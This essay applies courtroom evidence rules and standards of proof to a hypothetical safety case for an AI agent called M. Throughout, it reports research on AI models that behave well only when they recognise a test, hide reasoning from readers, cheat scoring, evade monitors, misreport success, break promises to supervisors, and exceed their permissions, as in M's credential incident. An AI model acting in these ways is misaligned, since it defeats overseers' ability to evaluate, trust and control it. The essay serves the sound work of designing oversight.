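An authentic log may still be a poor record. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) makes the deliberately provocative argument that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. Engineers decide in advance whether to log every request or one in 100, whether to keep the records for 30 days or 400, and whether to note which version of the model answered. A log may show that a manager approved an action but not how long he looked at it. In the mock interrogation that follows, the tutor rejects the suggestion that these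 choices are defensive, since most have ordinary engineering reasons. The narrower point still holds that design choices shape what a log records, and anyone who relies on the log should ask about them.

This affects E5. If the developer found the credential incident in a log that samples one request in 100, one recorded incident would suggest about 100 actual ones. If the log records every request, there was probably only one. The board has to know which kind of log it was before it can say how bad M's record is.

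*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a working draft of a US rule on deepfakes. Under the draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because courts have so far seen few such disputes.

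The first step would prevent idle accusations about M's logs, much as the rule about reasonable doubts does. But it suits disputes in which both sides can examine the item. An outsider who suspects that an hour is missing from M's log may be unable to show this without access to the log. The developer should therefore have to supply the custody record before anyone makes an accusation.

### Is M's written reasoning testimony?

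The board can treat E3 as an object or as testimony. As an object, it is authentic, because the file matches the copy on the server. But the developer offers it to show that M has no bad intent, and for that the text must truthfully explain why M acted as it did. The board is then relying on E3 much as it would rely on a witness.

The law has not settled how to treat statements of this kind. The American hearsay rule restricts testimony about what another person said out of court, and an AI system is not a person. Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* that the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks this leaves a gap, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury may hear.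 But according to Furman, the advisory committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Schum's tests do not apply neatly either. The test of veracity is whether witnesses believe what they say, and it is unclear whether M has beliefs in the required sense. A more practical test for the board is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action. Often it does not, or does so only partly. In experiments published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions, and the models frequently used a hint without mentioning it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

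These findings weaken E3 more than they would weaken a written plan to do harm. Courts similarly accept some hearsay when the speaker's statement went against their own interest, because people seldom make such statements falsely. If M had written that it would hide the credential from its supervisors, the board would need to take that very seriously. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, because M could act badly without writing one. E3 is also second-hand, since somebody had to read the reasoning from thousands of runs and report finding no bad plan. If another model did the reading, the board needs to know how often that model misses one.

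The committee's point about cross-examination is correct but incomplete. An examiner can question M as often as they like, but the answers will be more text of the same doubtful kind. The examiner can also delete or rewrite part of M's reasoning and see whether M then acts differently, which no lawyer can do with a witness. If M takes the same action regardless of the changes, the text did not drive the action. The board would learn more about the value of E3 from a series of such trials than from another thousand pages of clean reasoning.

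### How courts screen expert and machine evidence

A jury can seldom judge a chemist's method the way it can judge whether an ordinary witness had a clear view, so American federal judges examine expert evidence before the jury hears it. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed birth defects on a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges may weigh these factors flexibly, and no single factor is decisive.

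Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements.

Rule 702 covers a human expert who relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly cover the system's output when no expert presents it. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output. In the latest draft, a party would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such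 as convincing validation tests.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version in August 2025, and its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) counts two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It rewrote the text and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a submission from an advocacy group, describes an October symposium that would cover whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario has continued work on its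 own rules, and Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province expected to have the text in November.

Most objections to Rule 707 concern its scope and cost. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that only rich litigants could afford the experts. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 was already sufficient. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that courts should not have to translate a vocabulary made for human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms.

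That translation is at least roughly possible for a safety evaluation. The table applies the *Daubert* factors to E1 as evidence that M will stay within its permissions in use.

| Factor | M's 3,000 test runs | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Someone could predict M's behaviour in new work from the runs and check the prediction, but nobody has | In part |
| Peer review | Outsiders reviewed M, but nothing shows that they reviewed the tests | Not shown |
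| Known error rate | Nobody knows how often an agent that misbehaves in use would pass | No |
| Standards | No agreed standard says how to run or score such tests | No |
| General acceptance | Developers commonly use such tests but disagree about what a clean result proves | In part |

E1 is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that M took no unauthorised action in these particular runs, because other people can repeat the runs and engineers have already rechecked the scores. The screen therefore shows how broad a claim an evaluation can support, not whether the evaluation is good or bad. The developer, however, needs to support the broader claim.

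The draft committee note to Rule 707 adds useful questions about whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, unless a party offers validation studies that show a low error rate. If a second model scored M's test runs, the developer could easily do such a study of the second model. People could score a few hundred of the same runs, including some with planted violations, and count how often the second model missed one. A similar study of M itself would be much harder, because it would need many observed cases of misbehaviour in real use.

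### Should weak evidence be excluded or only discounted?

Judges screen expert evidence largely because jurors might give it too much weight, and American courts screen it less strictly when a judge decides the facts without a jury. A safety case usually goes to specialists, who can discount a weak test result. Excluding E3 would throw away information, since clean reasoning is still slightly more likely from a trustworthy agent than from an untrustworthy one.

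This objection is right about exclusion, but it assumes that specialists know how much to discount, and they may not. In the calculation for E2, a clean review multiplied the odds in M's favour by 2.4 at one hit rate and by 19 at another, and specialists cannot tell from their knowledge of machine learning which rate applies to these reviewers. The final decision may also belong to a board that knows less about AI than the reviewers do. And if reviewers accept every test at some discount, a developer has little reason to pay for a better one.

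A sensible compromise would be to admit all the evidence but limit how the board uses poorly validated evidence. Such evidence could raise a doubt about a claim or add to its existing support, but could not be its only support. E5 would count in full, because one incident is enough to show that M can exceed its permissions. E3 would stay in the file, but the developer could not rely on it alone for subclaim 3, that M does not form plans to act without authorisation. Similarly, the draft note to Rule 707 suggests that, when evidence passes the screen, the judge should consider warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it.

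### What outside examiners need to see

Most of these tests depend on records that only the developer holds. A 2026 investigation shows which ones matter. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the outside evaluator that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

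A table of passed and failed tasks could not have supported any of these findings. An examiner needs a record of who posted on the message board to count the agents there, and a record of actions traceable to each agent to count those that joined the attack. The finding about motive is the least secure of the three, because inferring motives from what agents wrote raises the same problem the board has with E3. For M, the equivalent request would cover the full log of the credential incident, M's reasoning at the time, its messages to other agents and its permissions that day.

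Companies do not always keep such records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. But according to ComplexDiscovery, a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until a law or contract requires a developer to keep its logs, it can delete the log of an incident before anyone outside knows to ask for it.

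If the records exist and the developer refuses to hand them over, the board may draw a conclusion from the refusal. Anglo-American law allows a fact-finder to infer that a party withholds an object or document because it would hurt that party's case. The law protects a defendant who declines to testify from the same inference, but a developer asking for approval has no comparable claim to protection. The refusal can still have an innocent reason. For example, M's tests, if published, could easily end up in the next model's training data, which is the problem E4 is meant to exclude.

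Redaction can deal with this if the reviewers see everything and the developer removes only what would be dangerous to publish. The reviewers should then be free to say publicly whether the missing passages affect their conclusions. If the developer can block unfavourable reviews, the public will see only favourable ones and cannot tell whether the absence of a review means that nobody looked or that somebody found a fault. Favourable reviews also lose some of their value, because readers don't know how many others the developer commissioned and withheld.

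## When one rival explanation covers all the evidence

Lawyers usually attack the other side's evidence one witness at a time. *Arguments in the Sacco and Vanzetti case* gives an example from the 1921 trial. Albert Frantello testified that Sacco was not one of the men he had seen leaning on a fence near the factory five minutes before the robbery. The prosecution replied that Frantello was a poor observer because he had misdescribed some of the jurors during cross-examination. This reply affects only Frantello's evidence, so a jury could accept it and still believe every other defence witness.

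Goodwin, who has used Wigmore charts with students, found that they work well when the alternative to "X did it" is simply "X did not do it", but less well when it is "Y did it, and framed X". Y might have paid the eyewitness to lie and put the knife in X's flat, so a single plot explains away every item of evidence. The person drawing the chart then has to copy the whole argument for the plot beside each item, which makes the chart unwieldy, or use cross-references. With cross-references, a reader can no longer judge a step by looking at the objections and answers next to it.

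### The rival explanation for M

The main opposing theory about M is that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. This would explain the 3,000 clean runs (E1). It would also explain the clean outside review (E2), because the reviewers' tasks were tests too, and the clean written reasoning (E3), if M can tell that people will read it. The theory is also consistent with the developer's statement that it kept the tests out of training (E4), because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

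The chart of M's evidence hid this because it listed test recognition as an objection to E1 only. Its objections to the other two items were that the reviewers missed something and that the written reasoning is incomplete. A board that gave each of the three objections a 10% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all three are correct at one in 1,000. But if M recognises tests, all three are probably correct. If the board thinks there is a 5% chance that M does, one in 1,000 is about 50 times too low.

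### What the clean runs can rule out

Some invented numbers show how much E1 helps. The board starts with three hypotheses about M and gives each a prior, the probability it assigns before seeing the test results:

- **Safe (0.90):** M takes no serious unauthorised actions, in tests or in use.
- **Unsafe and unaware (0.05):** M misbehaves in 1% of all tasks and cannot tell tests from real work.
- **Unsafe and test-aware (0.05):** M misbehaves in real work but never in a test.

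To update these figures, the board multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the results if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of these products. The safe model and the test-aware model are both certain to produce clean runs. The unaware model produces *n* clean runs with probability 0.99ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, the probability that M is safe is therefore 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.05).

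| Clean runs | Safe | Unsafe and unaware | Unsafe and test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.929 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 0.945 | 0.003 | 0.052 |
| 3,000 | 0.947 | almost 0 | 0.053 |
| 30,000 | 0.947 | almost 0 | 0.053 |

An unaware model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks would pass 3,000 runs about eight times in 100 trillion, so E1 nearly eliminates that hypothesis. Most of the increase in the probability that M is safe comes from the first 300 runs. Further runs leave it near 0.947, and the test-aware hypothesis ends up slightly more probable than it was at the start.

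The odds of a safe M against a test-aware one remain 18 to 1 after the tests, because the runs are equally probable under both hypotheses. Statisticians and some courts would say that E1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. The ceiling depends entirely on the priors. A board that started with 0.80 for safe and 0.15 for test-aware would never get above 0.842.

The calculation makes the extreme assumption that the test-aware M recognises every test. If it mistook one test in ten for real work, and misbehaved in 1% of those, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. The probability that M is safe would then rise to 0.997. If it mistook one test in 100, it would pass all the runs 74% of the time, and the probability that M is safe would reach only 0.960. The value of E1 therefore depends on how often M mistakes tests for real work. It also depends on how cautious M is,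 since a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching would pass even when it only suspected a test.

### How often models recognise tests

Anyone can invent an explanation that covers all the evidence, so a court would want some independent sign that Y had plotted against X. Similarly, a board should want some sign that models like M recognise tests and change their behaviour as a result. There is now a good deal of evidence that such models recognise tests.

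Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed the company's model o3 through part of its training. They counted how often the model wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment. In alignment tests, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%, before any safety training and without any such tests in the training. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the rise, because in one test scenario the model reasoned more and more about graders and oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

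These counts include only what a model writes down. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it recognises. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's model Mythos has acted on its awareness of being tested without any sign of it in its written reasoning.

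Anthropic therefore also looks at its models' internal activity, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier models did so in 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A board would need to know both to use the 43% in a calculation like the one above.

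OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion about its own tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three kinds of check: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect.

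### Does recognising a test make a model behave better?

Early evidence suggested that models sometimes behave well because they recognise they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers told o3 that the company would not release it if anyone discovered the underperformance. The model sometimes answered honestly only because it worked out that the whole situation was a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert misbehaviour rose when experimenters removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it.

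In a small experiment from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one extra line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment, but the rival explanation for M predicts this pattern.

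Other results point the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was meant to measure improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

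Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding by researchers at Google DeepMind. When the company's Gemini model interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game, it acted less ethically, apparently because it treated blackmailing a character as the solution.

So a test-aware M would have produced 3,000 clean runs only if it recognised the tests, worked out that they were about permissions, and tried to pass them. These conditions are a reason to lower the prior for the third hypothesis, perhaps well below 0.05, but they don't change the likelihood ratio, because a model that met them all would still pass every run. M's record also looks different from those of the six models, since its only known lapse occurred in real use.

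### Evidence that would tell the two explanations apart

OpenAI faced the same problem as M's board when it tested whether o3 would falsify a log. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in training to 0.7% at release, and the share of samples in which it wrote about graders and oversight in its reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may only have learned to stop mentioning its reasoning about the test, and they were still working on a way to tell which.

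More results of the same kind would not help. The developer needs a situation in which a safe model and a test-aware model would behave differently, and the most obvious such situation is real work. Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). About 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to the main version of a program without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

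Suppose that a test-aware M would misbehave in 1% of its real tasks, and that engineers examine 500 of them closely and find no violations. The chance of that result would be less than 1% if M were test-aware. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety would be about 150, and the probability that M is safe would rise from 0.947 to more than 0.999. If the engineers noticed only half of the violations, the ratio would fall to about 12 and the probability to 0.995, which is still far higher than another 30,000 test runs would make it. M must not be able to tell that anyone is checking, though, or the real tasks become another test. The company would also be taking the risk it wants to measure, so it should start with tasks in which M could do little damage.

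The board already has one piece of evidence from real use, the credential incident (E5), and it counts against M being safe. A safe M could still have caused the incident, because the top claim rules out only serious actions. But if a test-aware M were ten times as likely as a safe M to cause it, the odds in favour of safety would drop from 18:1 to less than 2:1, a probability of 0.64. The factor of ten is a guess, and the right factor depends on what M did with the credential. Even a factor of three would lower the probability to 0.86, which is less than it was before the 3,000 runs.

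The developer could also make its tests more like real work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and puts the new model in the earlier one's place. M's developer could do the same with its previous agent's recorded tasks. Anthropic has also added more realistic scenarios to its auditing tool (*Petri 2.0*, 2026). It is hard to remove every clue that the model is being tested. A comment on *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* imagines a developer who forgets to run tests with dates a year in the future, which would let a model recognise real use from the date.

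Experimenters can instead alter the model's internal activity. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic describes suppressing a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, while random changes of the same sort had much smaller effects. If M behaved the same after experimenters suppressed such a pattern, that would support the safe hypothesis, provided they had found the right pattern.

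Changing a model's beliefs can reveal its motives in a similar way. A Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on a late training version of o3. The researchers trained two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task. The other learned the reverse. Both then promised a supervisor not to edit a file, although they could finish their task only by editing it. The first copy broke its promise in 87% of cases and the second in 9%. A model that cared about what its developers wanted would have shown the opposite pattern. In ordinary training, caring about the grader's reward and caring about what the developers want lead to the same behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

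### How jurors compare stories

These experiments test one whole explanation against another. A Wigmore chart is poorly suited to this because it connects each statement only to the ones above, below and beside it. Goodwin suggests that a computer model like Paul Thagard's ECHO, in which any statement can affect any other, may be closer to what judging such cases requires. Psychologists have found that jurors also work with whole explanations.

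In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie showed people from a jury pool a film of a murder trial and asked them to think aloud about their verdicts. Caldwell had threatened the defendant, Johnson, with a razor in a bar. They fought later that evening, and Johnson stabbed him to death. The jurors put together a story about what had happened, rather than weighing each item of evidence separately and adding them up. They inferred about 45% of the events they mentioned, such as what each man had been trying to do, and took the rest from the testimony. People who favoured different verdicts told different stories.

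According to Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors build a story, learn from the judge what each possible verdict means, and choose the verdict that fits the story best. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, whether it is consistent, plausible and complete, and whether it is the only good story available. If two stories are equally coherent, jurors should be less sure of either.

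Pennington and Hastie tested whether the stories affect verdicts or only justify them afterwards. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), they gave all participants the same evidence but arranged each side's either in the order of events or in the order the witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of participants voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did and about 60% when both sides used the same order.

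The participants did not deliberate as a jury would, so the effect may be smaller in a real trial. But it could also mislead people who rely on a safety case. The developer presents its evidence as a connected account of why M is safe, while the rival explanation appears as scattered objections, if at all. Someone other than the developer should write out the rival explanation in full, with the evidence in an order that makes that explanation easy to follow.

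### Should a safety case compare whole explanations?

Two American law professors, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, think courts already decide cases by comparing explanations. Under their theory of relative plausibility, which they defend in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), a civil court finds for the side with the more plausible explanation. A criminal court convicts only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and none in which he is innocent. An explanation is more plausible if it covers more of the evidence, contradicts less of it, fits what people know about the world and needs fewer special assumptions. The fact-finder can also consider an explanation that neither side proposed.

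This approach has an obvious attraction for M, since nobody can say where a prior of 0.05 would come from. A board can still ask how well each explanation accounts for the evidence:

| Evidence | M is safe | M is unsafe and unaware of tests | M is unsafe and test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: clean test runs | Expected | Almost impossible | Expected |
| E2: clean outside review | Expected | Fairly surprising | Expected, if M knew it was under review |
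| E3: clean written reasoning | Expected | Possible | Expected, if M leaves some reasons out |
| E4: tests kept out of training | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| E5: use of the credential | Surprising | Expected | Expected |

Intelligence analysts use tables like this. Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, recommended them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) because evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them. In M's case, the first three items barely separate the safe explanation from the test-aware one. Only E5 clearly separates them, and it favours the test-aware explanation, which is not the one the developer wants to support.

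The main objection is that the best available explanation may still be improbable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. Suppose the board decides that M is safe with probability 0.40, unsafe and test-aware with probability 0.35, and unsafe with probability 0.25 because it misunderstands which credentials it may use. Safety is the best single explanation, but the probability that M is unsafe is 0.60. Stories make the problem worse, because added detail can make an account more convincing even though each detail is one more thing that could be false.

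Pardo and Allen reply that if all the explanations are bad, the party with the burden of proof should lose. They also allow a party to rely on several alternatives together. Both points matter for M because the developer has the burden of proof and the board does not need to know which unsafe explanation is correct. The board should therefore group the unsafe explanations and compare the safe explanation with the group. In the example, that comparison is 0.40 against 0.60, so the developer loses.

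A safety case should therefore set out the main rival explanations and what each predicts, mainly so that the developer knows which evidence to collect next. For approval, the developer should have to meet the standard that Allen and Pardo describe for prosecutors in criminal trials, which here means leaving no plausible explanation in which M is unsafe. Beating each rival separately should not be enough. The evidence about other models makes test awareness plausible, and the developer has not yet checked how M behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

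## Who must prove safety, and how strongly

Courts require stronger proof from prosecutors than from civil claimants because they regard a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. M's board likewise has to decide how much worse it would be to approve a dangerous agent than to reject a safe one. It also has to decide who must present evidence, and who loses if the evidence leaves the board unsure.

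### Producing evidence and persuading the fact-finder

In common-law countries, the burden of proof consists of two separate duties. A party with the *burden of production* must offer enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to decide in its favour. The judge checks this, and a party that falls short loses the point before the jury considers it. A party with the *burden of persuasion* must convince the fact-finder, and loses if doubt remains at the end of the trial.

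The two burdens can fall on different parties. According to *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of American evidence law, the accused in some places must first produce evidence that he acted in self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that he did not.

The same arrangement would suit doubts about M. The rule that reviewers must give a reason for each doubt would work as a burden of production. Once a reviewer had met that burden, the developer would have to persuade the board that the doubt was wrong.

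E4, the developer's statement that it kept the tests out of training, probably meets the burden of production, because a reasonable board could believe it. It may not meet the burden of persuasion if the board learns that the engineer searched only for exact copies of the tests.

Courts generally avoid making a party prove facts that only its opponent knows. They also consider what is usually true. Most people are sane, for example, so an accused person who pleads insanity has to produce evidence of it. In the *Indiana Law Journal*, Hay asks which allocation of the burden of proof would minimise the combined expense of resolving disputes and harm from wrong decisions. M's developer holds the logs, which is a reason to make it prove that M is safe. What is usually true gives less guidance, because nobody knows how many agents as capable as M are safe.

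An opponent can also produce a whole argument without taking on the burden of persuasion. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that adding a risk case to a safety case would do harm. A risk case for M could set out the test-aware explanation in full, and the developer would still have to persuade the board that the explanation was wrong.

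### Three standards of proof

American courts mainly use three standards of proof:

- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the claim is more likely to be true than false. This is the usual standard in civil cases, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** the claim is a good deal more likely to be true than false. Courts use this standard for some serious civil matters, such as fraud or ending a parent's rights over a child.
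- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt:** the evidence leaves the fact-finder firmly convinced. The prosecution must meet this standard in a criminal trial.

In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained why one standard of proof is not enough. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous, and the Supreme Court had to decide how strongly Texas must prove its case.

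According to Burger, a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties. In a dispute over money, a mistake against either side is about equally bad, so they share the risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all the risk. Addington could lose his liberty, which was significantly worse than anything the state could lose, so the Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was not enough.

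The Court also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and settled on the middle standard. Doctors and relatives would keep observing a patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. A mistaken release would hurt the patient too, if he needed treatment. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove a prediction of dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt, given how uncertain psychiatric diagnosis is.

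An AI developer could also use this last argument, since the top claim about M is a prediction too. But difficulty of proof is a poor reason to accept more danger unless mistakes are tolerable. The company can withdraw M from internal use within minutes, which supports a lower standard of proof for a small trial. If it published M's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it could not recall them because anyone might have copied them.

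### The numbers judges give

Courts usually avoid attaching numbers to these standards, and some avoid defining them at all. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite a federal appeals court, which observed that Illinois instructs its trial judges not to define reasonable doubt for the jury. They also cite the Supreme Court, which remarked in 1954 that explaining the term seldom makes it clearer to jurors.

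Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in the Eastern District of New York, was an exception. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), he had to sentence a man who had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case. The government said the man belonged to the Gambino crime family, which would mean a longer sentence. Before deciding how strongly the government had to prove this, Weinstein gave his own figure for each standard of proof and reported a survey of ten judges in his district. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) put similar questions to 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, between 2007 and 2012.

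| Standard | Weinstein's figure | Answers in his district | Average of 124 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Over 50% | Just over 50% to 51% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing | Over 70% | 60% to 75% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% or more | 76% to 95% | 90.1% |

In surveys published in 1971 and 1982, judges said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires, on average, an 89% and a 90.3% probability of guilt. Individual judges disagreed much more. About a third of those in the 1971 survey chose 100%, which no real evidence could reach. One of Weinstein's colleagues put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 85% and a supposedly weaker standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, at 90%.

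Weinstein estimated that the exact figure might matter in no more than one criminal case in ten, because the evidence is usually either much stronger or much weaker than the standard requires. M could easily be a case where it matters. In the previous section's invented calculation, 3,000 clean runs brought the probability that M is safe to 0.947, which would satisfy most judges in Weinstein's district but not Weinstein.

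Some evidence suggests that numbers convey a standard of proof better than words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 study in which changing the standard's legal definition made no difference to the verdicts of students in mock trials. When the researchers expressed the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, higher figures led to more acquittals.

Judge Richard Posner doubted that numbers would help juries but accepted that they help investors and scientists. A board deciding whether to use M is more like an investor or a research team than a jury, so his objection has little force here. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a more relevant warning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA had turned engineers' subjective judgements into figures while ignoring the historical record, and its estimates of the risk were far too low. M's board could set a numerical standard,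 but it should also ask how the developer arrived at any probability that meets it.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The board can calculate a standard of proof from the losses its two possible mistakes would cause. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, *L* the average loss from deploying it if it is unsafe, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe.

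Deploying has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, because the loss occurs only if the system is unsafe. Withholding has an expected loss of *p* × *B*. The board should deploy only if the expected loss from deploying is smaller:

(1 − *p*)*L* < *pB*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *L* < *p*(*L* + *B*), so the rule is:

**Deploy only if *p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).**

In other words, the odds that the system is safe must be greater than *L*/*B*. Suppose that a safe M would save the company $5 million a year:

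| Loss if M is unsafe (*L*) | *L*/*B* | M must be safe with a probability above | Chance of being unsafe must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| $50 million | 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| $50 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |

The row for 10 matches the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 90.9%. The 124 judges' average of 90.1% implies a ratio of about nine to one, close to Blackstone's.

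Blackstone's ratio compares how bad it is to convict an innocent person with how bad it is to acquit a guilty one, but it does not predict how often each mistake will happen. A court that heard only overwhelming evidence would convict almost no innocent people, even if its threshold for conviction were a 90.9% probability of guilt.

*Fatico* also quotes the medieval Jewish scholar Maimonides, who thought it better to free a thousand sinners than to kill one innocent person. That ratio would put the threshold at 99.9%, but Maimonides demanded certainty. He feared that judges who could punish on a high probability would gradually accept lower ones. A board with a product to launch might also gradually lower its threshold, which is a good reason to fix it before anyone sees the test results.

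After the 3,000 clean runs, the odds that M is safe are about 18 to 1, so the board could accept a possible loss of up to 18 times the benefit, or $90 million. If the credential incident (E5) is ten times as likely with a test-aware M as with a safe one, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1 and the limit to $9 million. A close check of 500 real tasks that found nothing would raise the odds to about 270 to 1, which is high enough to accept a possible loss of $1 billion but far too low for $50 billion.

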